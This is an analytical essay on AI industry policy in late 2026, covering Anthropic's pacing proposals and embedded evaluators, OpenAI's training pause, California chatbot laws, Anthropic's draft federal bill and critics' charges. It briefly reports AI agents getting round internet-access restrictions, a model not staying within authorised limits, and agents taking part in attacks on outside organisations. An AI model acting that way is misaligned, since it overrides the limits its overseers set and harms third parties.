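While people still need months to develop each new model, the wait slows a company fairly little, because its researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. The limit starts to matter a great deal only when development time falls towards the length of the wait. It is therefore mainly a safeguard against a runaway process, and would do less to slow the progress that worried Amodei in September.

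The proposed law would apply the wait only to models that are much more capable than earlier ones. A company might avoid the wait by making several small improvements instead of one large one, unless the regulator counted them together.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The plan for evaluators is the most concrete part of the September essay, and the one Anthropic and OpenAI were quickest to accept. An outside tester who receives a finished model can find out whether it will help with a weapon, but not whether the company skipped a safety check during training or let its staff use an untested version. Amodei wants evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

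According to Infobae, he proposed giving evaluators a desk in the office, a badge, a company computer and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. They could speak to employees directly and publish their conclusions without Anthropic editing them. The company could remove sensitive information, but could not black out a finding just because it was unfavourable.

The two categories will sometimes overlap. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new training method makes a model more deceptive. Anthropic could reasonably refuse to let a report describe the method, because it is a valuable secret, but a reader who doesn't know the method may learn very little from the finding.

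A voluntary scheme also lets the company choose its evaluator and set the terms of the audit. Conrad Stosz, the former government testing official, raised this objection in September. He now works for an independent evaluator, so he has a professional interest in the answer, but the objection doesn't depend on who makes it. The company can also decline to invite an evaluator back.

An evaluator that depended on fees from two or three AI companies would have the same problem as TransFair, the fair trade certifier whose largest customers were the hardest to refuse. METR, Amodei's example of a suitable evaluator, has generally declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

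Amodei himself compares the arrangement to banking, where examiners have independence and authority that the voluntary version lacks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stations examiners permanently in the largest national banks. A bank cannot choose them or send them away, it pays the agency through compulsory fees, and the agency can order it to change its conduct. Bank examiners must keep their findings confidential, so Amodei's evaluators would be freer to publish, but they would have much less power. The law he proposed in November would narrow that difference by letting officials block a model.

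People who work inside a company can also come to share its outlook. In 2014 Carmen Segarra, a former Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, released recordings in which her Fed colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge Goldman. The New York Fed rejected her account. An evaluator who could neither stop a model nor explain what was wrong with it would be an example of what Philip Selznick called formal co-optation.

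By the end of November, Amodei had reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. thezvi called the original commitment excellent but thinks it has not fully held up in practice. The companies have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### The record from September to December

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
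|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a voluntary accord with President Trump |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google releases four Gemini 4 models |
| 26 October | Anthropic's share prospectus mentions a training delay |
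| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Amodei describes the training delay and the 14-day wait |

OpenAI's pause was the broadest of these measures, covering training, evaluation and any use of its most capable models with tools, except for work it had specifically exempted. According to the Press Trust of India, it followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. These decisions were probably expensive, but they are weaker evidence of a new policy on pacing, because a company whose agents have just escaped their restrictions has urgent reasons to stop, regardless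 of its views on the speed of the industry.

The White House accord added few obligations. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee the arrangement, and the same day promised never to "stifle" AI. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei wrote that it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, but an external auditor can do the job without working inside the company.

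Anthropic's main step was to delay pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Amodei announced on X that the company had "delayed pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks", in a post that Freedom Bunker reproduced. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, and may move it again if Amodei is dissatisfied with progress on security and alignment.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that make models more capable or run them. More than 100 others were following, including some senior technical leaders. Anthropic had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and had built restricted computing clusters that would make its models harder to steal.

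Smaller-scale research continued throughout the delay. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that this would recover some of the lost time, but by no means all. Diario TI reports that he presented the measures as experiments and did not promise to make them permanent.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, questions whether the delay can be verified, since no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. But the post also supplies the best evidence that the delay was real. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had recently chosen to delay a new model for more than a month to protect it better against theft. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so Anthropic probably did postpone something.

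The 14-day wait is harder to check. It bars a newly trained frontier model from research meant to make later models more capable, but allows work on safety and security. Anthropic decides which category a project belongs to. Safety work and capability work overlap, as Richard Ren and his colleagues found with safety tests, so even well-meaning staff may struggle to classify a project. The law Amodei wants would make every leading company wait four to six times as long as Anthropic now does.

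Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped selling new models. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian article that draws on CNBC, reports that both companies said they intended to slow their work, not halt it. The releases therefore did not break a promise. However, neither company published a schedule in September to measure a slowdown against, so the releases alone do not establish whether either one slowed down.

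### Whether the delay cost anything

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay could use up half its lead. It did face competition, as Google was releasing new models during the same weeks. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone, but it delayed alone in this instance.

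The delay will mostly affect a future model, though. Anthropic released its existing products as usual before the share sale, except for some newer models that it held back from general release until it could detect misuse better. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had earlier held back Mythos for four months, longer than the new delay, and that this attracted much less attention.

Alberto takes Amodei's worries at face value, but mentions readers who consider the first essay a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale. The timing gives their suspicion some support. Karpf noted in September that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. The second essay also contained some good news for shareholders, describing how Claude was helping Anthropic replace software it had bought from other companies. Mynavi News reported that shares in Salesforce,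 Adobe and Workday fell that day.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 5% according to CNBC, and by about 7% during the morning according to Tech Trenches. Index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, so neither figure measures how investors reacted to the essay. The prospectus also counts against the marketing explanation, at least for the delay itself. Before the share sale, Anthropic disclosed the delay as a business risk and warned that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow it down compared with competitors. Amodei presented the delay as leadership after the sale.

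### Whether pacing displaced the pause

Critics such as Daniel Kokotajlo and ControlAI have a different complaint, that "pacing" wastes political will and lacks commitments. This complaint would stand even if the delay were expensive and Amodei were entirely sincere. On this view, "pacing" gives worried politicians something to support that leaves the companies free to continue.

The texts support half of the charge of co-option. Amodei rejects a pause in the same essay in which he calls for a speed limit, and the July letter attracted its signatures partly because it avoided the word "pause". The campaigners have not been granted their main request.

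It is much less clear that the pressure on the companies fell. In November a coalition of nonprofits sued five AI developers, so at least some groups were still pressing them. A pause was not close to becoming American policy before Amodei wrote, and the president refused even Amodei's milder version. That could change after January 2027, when the Democrats take control of Congress. If legislators who might have considered a halt then settle for a waiting period, the campaigners will have a stronger case.

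Amodei's proposals could also help campaigners. A regulator with the power to block training runs could block more of them than he intends, and campaigners could press it to do so. They can already hold Anthropic to its January deadline for deciding whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin pretraining. The evaluators it has given access may be able to publish whether they agree with its decision.

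## Safety laws drafted by the companies

In his November principles, Amodei left the drafting of the law to others. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each backed a legal text, OpenAI on children's use of chatbots and Anthropic on catastrophic risk. A company that helps write a law can give advocates part of what they want while influencing who enforces it and how easily anyone can strengthen it later.

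### Two rival ballot measures

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required companion chatbots, which simulate human relationships, to meet basic safety standards before companies offered them to children. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for parents, had sponsored the bill. Its *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Newsom signed a narrower bill instead.

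Californians can bypass the governor by collecting enough signatures to put a proposed law to the voters. According to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*, Common Sense filed such a proposal a week after the veto, reusing much of the bill's language. Its main points, summarised in the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Products* (2025), included a ban on giving children AI products that presented an "unacceptable risk".

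OpenAI filed a competing measure on 5 December. CalMatters (2026) reported that the measure's requirements, listed by Ballotpedia (2025), largely repeated the narrower bill Newsom had already signed.

| Subject | Common Sense's draft | OpenAI's draft | Joint text, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's access | No products with an "unacceptable risk", including some companion chatbots | Chatbots must tell users under 18 that they are AI | Access allowed, but no simulated romance, fostering of emotional dependence or claims to be sentient |
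| Checks on companies | Risk assessments, risk labels and independent audits | A protocol on suicide and self-harm, with annual reports to the state | Annual risk assessments, and independent audits sent to the attorney general |
| Personal data | No sale or sharing without consent for anyone under 18 | No comparable rule | No sale or sharing without a parent's consent, and no advertising aimed at children |
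| Phones in schools | Banned | No comparable rule | Dropped |

Under a clause in each draft, if both measures passed, only the one with more votes would become law. If 60% of voters approved Common Sense's measure and 62% approved OpenAI's, Common Sense's would be void despite its clear majority. A milder measure could therefore defeat the stronger one without persuading anybody to vote against it. Critics told CalMatters that OpenAI filed its measure for this purpose.

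On 9 January 2026 the two sides announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the text and welcomed OpenAI's "full support". The measure went well beyond OpenAI's draft. Companies would have to estimate users' ages. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) would also require them to let parents receive an alert if a child expressed an intent to harm themselves.

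Common Sense gave up its school phone ban, a rule that would have kept children away from chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk, and private lawsuits. Its original measure allowed both the state and individuals to seek money, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025). The joint measure left enforcement to the attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). OpenAI had moved further than Common Sense on most subjects, but the concession on lawsuits was valuable to OpenAI because several families were already suing it.

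Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was unusually open about the other benefit, which was borrowing an advocate's legitimacy. He told KQED that Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that such trust was "incredibly important for the societal license to be able to operate".

### Who paid, who objected and what became law

OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign. The campaign committee's registered name identifies OpenAI as its sponsor, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form filed with the state in January. But the committee did not mention OpenAI on its website or in its emails to children's groups, according to a San Francisco Standard investigation summarised in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*. The investigation also found that OpenAI provided all of the committee's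 money. The leader of one nonprofit described "a very grimy feeling" on learning of OpenAI's involvement, and at least two groups left the coalition.

Other advocates had objected to the measure before they knew about the emails. In February, two groups that had sponsored Californian technology laws wrote to legislators that the measure would shield companies from stronger existing laws. They also objected that its protections covered only "severe harms", which left out much of the emotional distress a chatbot can cause. John Bennett, director of one of the groups, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, complained in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* that Common Sense had negotiated without the groups that had worked with it on the vetoed bill.

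Bennett was also worried that the law would be hard to improve later. The measure would change the state's Business and Professions Code, although early reports called it a constitutional amendment, and the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described OpenAI's amended filing as a statutory initiative. Even so, Bennett said, legislators would need a two-thirds vote to change it. As chatbots changed, a rule that looked strong in 2026 could therefore become an upper limit on protection within a few years.

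In March a larger coalition, including the privacy group EPIC, asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. The coalition wrote in its letter that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules" (quoted in EPIC, 2026).

By then the sponsors had put the measure on hold and begun negotiating with the legislature. The negotiations produced SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. His parents have sued OpenAI. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) endorsed the bill on the company's behalf and presented it as building on the ballot measure. Newsom signed it on 10 September with OpenAI's public support, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

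The new law kept the joint measure's age checks, independent audits and alerts to parents. It also limits how long children can talk to chatbots and could make companies liable if they fail to act on a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

The outcome doesn't fit the definition of co-optation well. Common Sense did not get its ban on the riskiest chatbots, but within a year OpenAI went from lobbying against one children's chatbot law to endorsing another with real obligations. The joint measure on its own would have been a better example of co-optation, because it might have satisfied voters while making stronger rules much harder to pass. The groups that Common Sense left out of the negotiations probably deserve some credit for preventing that. They pushed the dispute back to the legislature, where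 OpenAI was one of many parties and a simple majority can usually amend the law later.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October 2026 that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress, after Politico reported it. *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, outlines the bill. It would require developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a strong security programme. It would also let the federal government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

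California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, already used these figures to define a catastrophic risk. But in SB 53 they determine which dangers a company has to plan for, even ones that are years away, while in Anthropic's draft they determine when the government may step in, and the danger has to be imminent.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, described the procedure in posts that thezvi collected. The head of a federal agency would have to explain in detail why nothing short of a restriction would prevent the catastrophe. The restriction would then need approval from a judge, who would not defer to the agency's view. The draft told the judge to consider the harm to the developer but, according to Calvin, not the harm of failing to impose the restriction.

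Suppose evaluators thought a new model had a 2% chance of helping somebody cause a pandemic within three years, and that such a pandemic would kill a million people. The expected toll would be 20,000 deaths, far above the figure of 50. But a judge might well decide that a small chance spread over three years was not an imminent risk, and the company could keep selling the model.

The draft's audit rules were stronger in some respects. Developers would employ independent auditors continuously instead of hiring them for a single inspection, and the auditors would have fairly good access to information. But they would not need a government licence. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, warned that without licences, auditors would compete to offer companies "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

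The bill would also have preempted much state law. According to one reading that thezvi quotes, states could no longer have made rules on disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside evaluation or incident reporting. That would have removed almost all of SB 53 and of New York's RAISE Act, a similar law. Calvin's strongest objection was to a clause that seemed intended to stop states from enforcing court orders to suspend an AI model. A state court can order a company to stop doing something dangerous even if no law mentions AI. Calvin concluded that the bill would leave people less protected from catastrophe than they already were.

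### Comparing it with the alternatives

Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had already introduced a similar bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the House that summer. It would give a federal agency wide powers to write detailed safety rules, which Anthropic's draft almost entirely lacked, and stronger powers to shut down a model in an emergency. Anthropic's draft had better provisions on transparency and on auditors, but it would have overridden more state law.

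Anthropic wrote in its June framework that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, quoted a more exact condition from the framework, that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal rules matched or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. Bores thought the October draft was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state law, for example on models that companies use only internally. If he was right, the draft failed Anthropic's own condition for overriding the states.

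Bullock was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with proposing more than its rivals had. But he thought a new bill should go further than the FRONTIER Act, because political support for safety had grown since the summer. A company spokesperson defended the draft, telling AFP that it would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". This was accurate, but Calvin's complaint was about how seldom the government could use that power.

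Bullock also offered the best reason for the weak federal powers, which is that someone who took safety seriously might still not trust the president to use a shutdown power honestly. Anthropic had grounds for this worry, because the administration had designated it a supply chain risk and in June had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The journalist Kelsey Piper came to a similar but less sympathetic conclusion, that the company was terrified of giving the executive branch a flexible power to stop it.

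But distrust of the president doesn't explain why Anthropic wanted to weaken the states. Someone who feared that the White House would misuse its power, or fail to use it, would normally want state courts to keep their power. Anthropic could answer that dozens of different state rules would be unworkable, but that is an argument about convenience, and the company had said in June that it would accept this inconvenience until Congress passed a strong law. thezvi, who had expected an attempt to pass preemption before the new Congress arrived, thought the draft looked like the work of an opponent of regulation.

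Amodei's November principles, published six weeks later, moved Anthropic's public position towards the critics' by including licensed testers and a power to block models even if no catastrophe was imminent. The critics may have changed his mind, or the earlier draft may have been an opening offer to a Republican Congress, made before the party lost the midterm elections.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's

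After criticising the draft, Calvin gave nine reasons to doubt that Anthropic was acting on its own warnings. thezvi reproduces them with Amodei's reply. Four concerned the speed of Anthropic's work, including its chip-design team, $500 billion of computing deals and its use of Claude to develop AI. Two concerned looser safety policies. The last three were a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfigured test for incidents in which Claude attacked outside organisations, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill.

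Amodei answered that the first four items on Calvin's list were ordinary business that predated his call for slower development. He defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better. He also listed things Anthropic had done over the past year that helped safety and cost it money, and argued that they far outweighed Calvin's list.

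The table shows both what a company gave up by acting and what else might have led it to do the same thing, because the test for a costly signal depends on both.

| Anthropic's act | What it cost | Other reasons to do it | Value as a signal of concern about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filters on biology questions | Frustrated scientists, and sales lost to more permissive rivals | Avoiding blame for an attack | Strong |
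| Holding back Mythos from February to June | Four months of wider sales and part of its lead | Avoiding blame for hacking | Fairly strong |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Government work and other business | Loyalty of staff and customers | Strong, but about surveillance and weapons |
| Refusing Chinese-controlled customers | Short-term revenue | Keeping its models from Chinese competitors | Moderate |
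| Supporting SB 53 | Political attacks | The law mostly required what Anthropic already did | Moderate |
| Supporting limits on chip exports to China | Friction with industry partners | Slowing Chinese competitors | Weak |
| Calling for a government power to block models | Political attacks | Little cost until a law passes | Weak after the October draft |
| Publishing long safety reports | Staff time | Publicity and customers' trust | Weak |

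The biology filters are the most convincing example. Suppose users send 10 million biology questions, and 100 are attempts to make a weapon. A filter that catches 99% of those attempts and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the innocent questions would stop 99 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. Anthropic loses goodwill with each mistake, and Amodei says competitors advertise their looser filters to the same customers. Outsiders can check this by asking biologists.

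The call for a government power to block AI models has lost much of its value. Amodei first made it in a June essay. He says that few people took the idea seriously then and that opponents attacked him for it. In October his company proposed to Congress a version that the government could hardly ever use.

Amodei's strongest examples are also all decisions that Anthropic made for itself and could reverse. They are good evidence that the company cares about catastrophic risk and will sometimes make sacrifices to reduce it. But Calvin's complaint about the bill was that Anthropic did not want anyone else to be able to make the company stop. A company can be sincere about the danger and still believe it is the best judge of what to do, and Amodei's examples are consistent with that.

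### Subpoenas and election money

Amodei thanked Calvin for his criticism and said a company of Anthropic's size should face some every day. OpenAI had responded to Calvin very differently a year earlier, in August 2025, when a sheriff's deputy came to his house at dinner time with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. Encode, which then had three full-time staff, had filed a brief supporting part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional company. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding Encode, which said he was not. OpenAI also asked for Encode's private communications about SB 53, which the legislature was then debating.

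OpenAI subpoenaed at least six other nonprofits that had criticised it. The Decoder reported that Ann O'Leary, then a lawyer representing the company, said the aim was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations". OpenAI suspected a connection between Musk and one of the groups partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The owners explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

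OpenAI was facing a lawsuit from a rich competitor and could reasonably ask who was paying for the briefs against it. It had less reason to demand Encode's communications about a state bill that was not part of the case. In January 2026, O'Leary signed OpenAI's form for the children's safety coalition. The form disclosed the company's sponsorship but the coalition's emails did not, which fits poorly with her earlier concern for transparency.

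Even a weak subpoena can harm a small nonprofit, because answering it requires weeks of work and legal fees that a large company would barely notice. But this one also made Encode better known. When Calvin described it publicly in October 2025, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great". The publicity fits Bonnie Meguid's account of how open opposition can help a small rival.

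AI companies and investors have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports light national rules in place of state ones, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Its first announced target was Bores, who was running for Congress after sponsoring the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own funds.

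Two former congressmen, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, responded by founding Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. The money helped advocates compete with a much richer opponent, but it also made one of the companies they want to regulate an important donor. The group may find it awkward to campaign against Anthropic's own draft bill, even if Anthropic never asks it not to.

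This hostility helps in judging the friendlier cases, because a company that thought advocates were powerless would have no reason to subpoena them or spend millions defeating their allies. A company can also use several strategies at once. Within about a year, people at OpenAI opposed a children's chatbot bill, subpoenaed critics, paid for a children's safety coalition and endorsed a new law.

### OpenAI's turn and the charge of regulatory capture

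On 9 September 2026, the day before Newsom signed Adam's Law, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing system in May 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". In March 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House to protect companies from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testing.

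The word "mandatory" was therefore a real change from OpenAI's position in 2025, and it came weeks after the company disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. The change's value to advocates depends on whether national rules would add to state laws or replace them. If national rules replaced state laws, a company could have fewer obligations than before, even though the new rules were mandatory.

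Some opponents of regulation think this was always the plan. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. A month later Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. When a senator responded by calling for regulation, Yann LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." LeCun thought the real aim was to regulate freely available models out of existence.

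Amodei replied to Sacks that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53, a law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million a year. His claim about the exemption is mostly right. SB 53 applies only to developers that train models with an enormous amount of computing power, and its most demanding requirements apply to those above the revenue threshold. A smaller company that trained such a model would still have to publish some information and report serious incidents, but very few start-ups could afford to train one.

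The threshold gives less protection to a company just above it. If compliance cost $10 million a year regardless of a company's size, it would take 2% of revenue from a developer earning $500 million and 0.02% from one earning $50 billion. The rule protects the start-ups that Sacks mentioned but could still burden the few mid-sized companies most likely to challenge the leaders. It also doesn't fully answer LeCun's objection, because it would cover a large company that releases its models freely, and start-ups that build on those models would suffer if the company stopped releasing them.

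Sacks accused Anthropic of promoting state regulation to hurt its competitors, but a year later the company drafted a bill that proposed to abolish much of that regulation. The bill would have helped every leading developer, including Anthropic's rivals, by replacing several sets of rules with one that the government would struggle to enforce. It is closer to regulatory capture than anything in SB 53, and its strongest critics were safety advocates.

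## The Center for AI Safety disputes Anthropic's safety claim

Anthropic was already on the defensive after its draft bill leaked, as Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. A month later, on 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety attacked the company's reputation as a whole in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and that it uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. They also say it has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation, and they conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

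The Center for AI Safety announced that it had "joined" the coalition, which understated its part. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the Center had led the statement. The announcement's wording probably misled few people, since the statement's website gives the Center's email addresses and Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, named the Center as the organiser the next day.

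### Two complaints in one statement

The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that at least 80 people had signed by the launch, and more than 1,000 had signed within a week. The signatories include two Nobel laureates, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics and the heads of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. Rumman Chowdhury and Émile Torres also signed, though they have long thought that talk of extinction gets too much attention.

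The most surprising names belong to people who want AI to develop faster. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that promotes faster AI development. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, is a prominent supporter of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

Supporters of open models also object to Anthropic. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, a hostile opinion article, reports that nearly every large AI company signed a letter in July in favour of permissive rules for such models, but that Anthropic refused. Amodei says he doesn't want to ban open models, but he wants mandatory safety tests and action against rivals who train their models on Claude's answers. To a company that gives its models away, those proposals look like an attempt to shut it down.

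The coalition's members therefore have two nearly opposite complaints. PauseAI's leaders think Anthropic wants rules too weak to stop it, while the accelerationists think it wants rules strict enough to burden everyone else. Both groups can agree with the phrase "self-serving regulation". The Center had worded its 2023 extinction statement in much the same way, so that people with different views could support it.

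A few signatories also have ties to Anthropic's competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, advises xAI, although he has said he takes a salary of one dollar and no shares.

### Checking the charges

Anthropic's share prospectus supports much of the charge about self-improving AI. Mint reports that the company told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and called this a potential competitive advantage. In September Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn about the process in public but are "pedal to the metal" on it in private. But the prospectus is public, so on this point Anthropic has been fairly open about doing what it warns against.

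It is harder to show that Anthropic is racing to be first. After the White House accord in September, the company said that "you can't do safety from second place", and Nathan Calvin includes the remark in his list of complaints. But the same prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had delayed a new model. People at Anthropic also still direct the research, so the virtuous cycle is not yet the runaway process that Amodei fears. Critics reasonably reply that a company could drift from the virtuous cycle into the runaway process without deciding to.

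The charge about branding is true, and Anthropic hardly disputes the facts behind it. Amodei's Race to the Top depends on recruits choosing the company for its safety practices. As trading began, he said there was "a gigantic difference" between an AI industry that gives little attention to safety and one obsessed with it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026). But a company may use a good reputation to attract people if it has earned one. Doing so is safetywashing only if the reputation is exaggerated, which depends on whether the remaining charges are true.

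As the signatories say, Anthropic weakened its pledges when version 3 of its scaling policy dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. But the company announced and explained that change, and Holden Karnofsky defended it at length, so "quietly" is the wrong word for it. The word better describes May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before first applying it. In the list that thezvi reproduces, Calvin also complains that Anthropic was the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its scaling policy, with nothing binding on models it uses only internally.

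Heidy Khlaaf also thinks Anthropic's reputation was undeserved, but for a different reason. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says the company dropped a "veneer of safety" when it changed its policy in February. She thinks the policy was mistaken from the start because it focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from existing chatbots. Criminals have used Claude for fraud, and recently to steal Mexican government data. Restoring the promise whose loss the Center complains about would not satisfy her.

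The evidence on lobbying is the most mixed. According to Mint, the Center says Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to amend SB 1047, an early AI safety bill, by removing a power to act against developers before any harm had occurred. After the legislators amended it, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed it. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, criticised an early version of New York's RAISE Act as too broad.

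Anthropic has also supported rules that its rivals resisted. It endorsed California's SB 53, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the companies disagreed over a proposal in Massachusetts. The proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. In California, Anthropic asked for a weaker law than advocates wanted, then accepted a stronger one than the rest of the industry did.

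The October draft bill is the signatories' best evidence that this pattern had changed. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company would revise the parts overriding state law so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and ensuring that a lab can shut a model down. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that this response was better than defending the text, but still unacceptable.

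### Safe compared with what

Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked about the statement. A spokesperson had defended the company's record in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned, claiming "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

This defence and the Center's accusation can both be true, because Anthropic compares itself with other companies, whereas the signatories say it is not safe at all. In July 2025, for example, SaferAI ranked Anthropic first but still judged its risk management weak. Mowshowitz had similarly written in October that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

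The signatories did not test any models. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), a Brazilian news report, points out that they criticise the company's conduct and offer no technical assessment. According to thezvi, METR, which did look at some of the technical evidence, questioned the methods in one of Anthropic's risk reports in the autumn but agreed that the risk was low. That finding supports Anthropic's case on its existing models, but the signatories are mainly worried about the ones it intends to build.

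Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had already conceded the main point about those future models, writing in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted by Davis in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*. Davis's article takes its title from the heading of the first of five sections in Anthropic's Public Benefit Report, published in October. Anthropic evidently meant the heading as a goal, since the section discusses the limits of its safeguards. But a reader who saw only the heading would believe the opposite of what Hubinger wrote.

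If a safe company must know how to control a superintelligence, no company in the industry is safe. The Center says it names only Anthropic because no other company presents itself as an AI safety company.

Anthropic can also point to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which, according to Exame, can elect most of the board even now that the public can buy shares. An earlier forum critique, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argues that the trust is weak and too open to investors' influence. Outsiders won't be able to judge whether that is true until the trust and the shareholders disagree.

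### Why attack the nearest company

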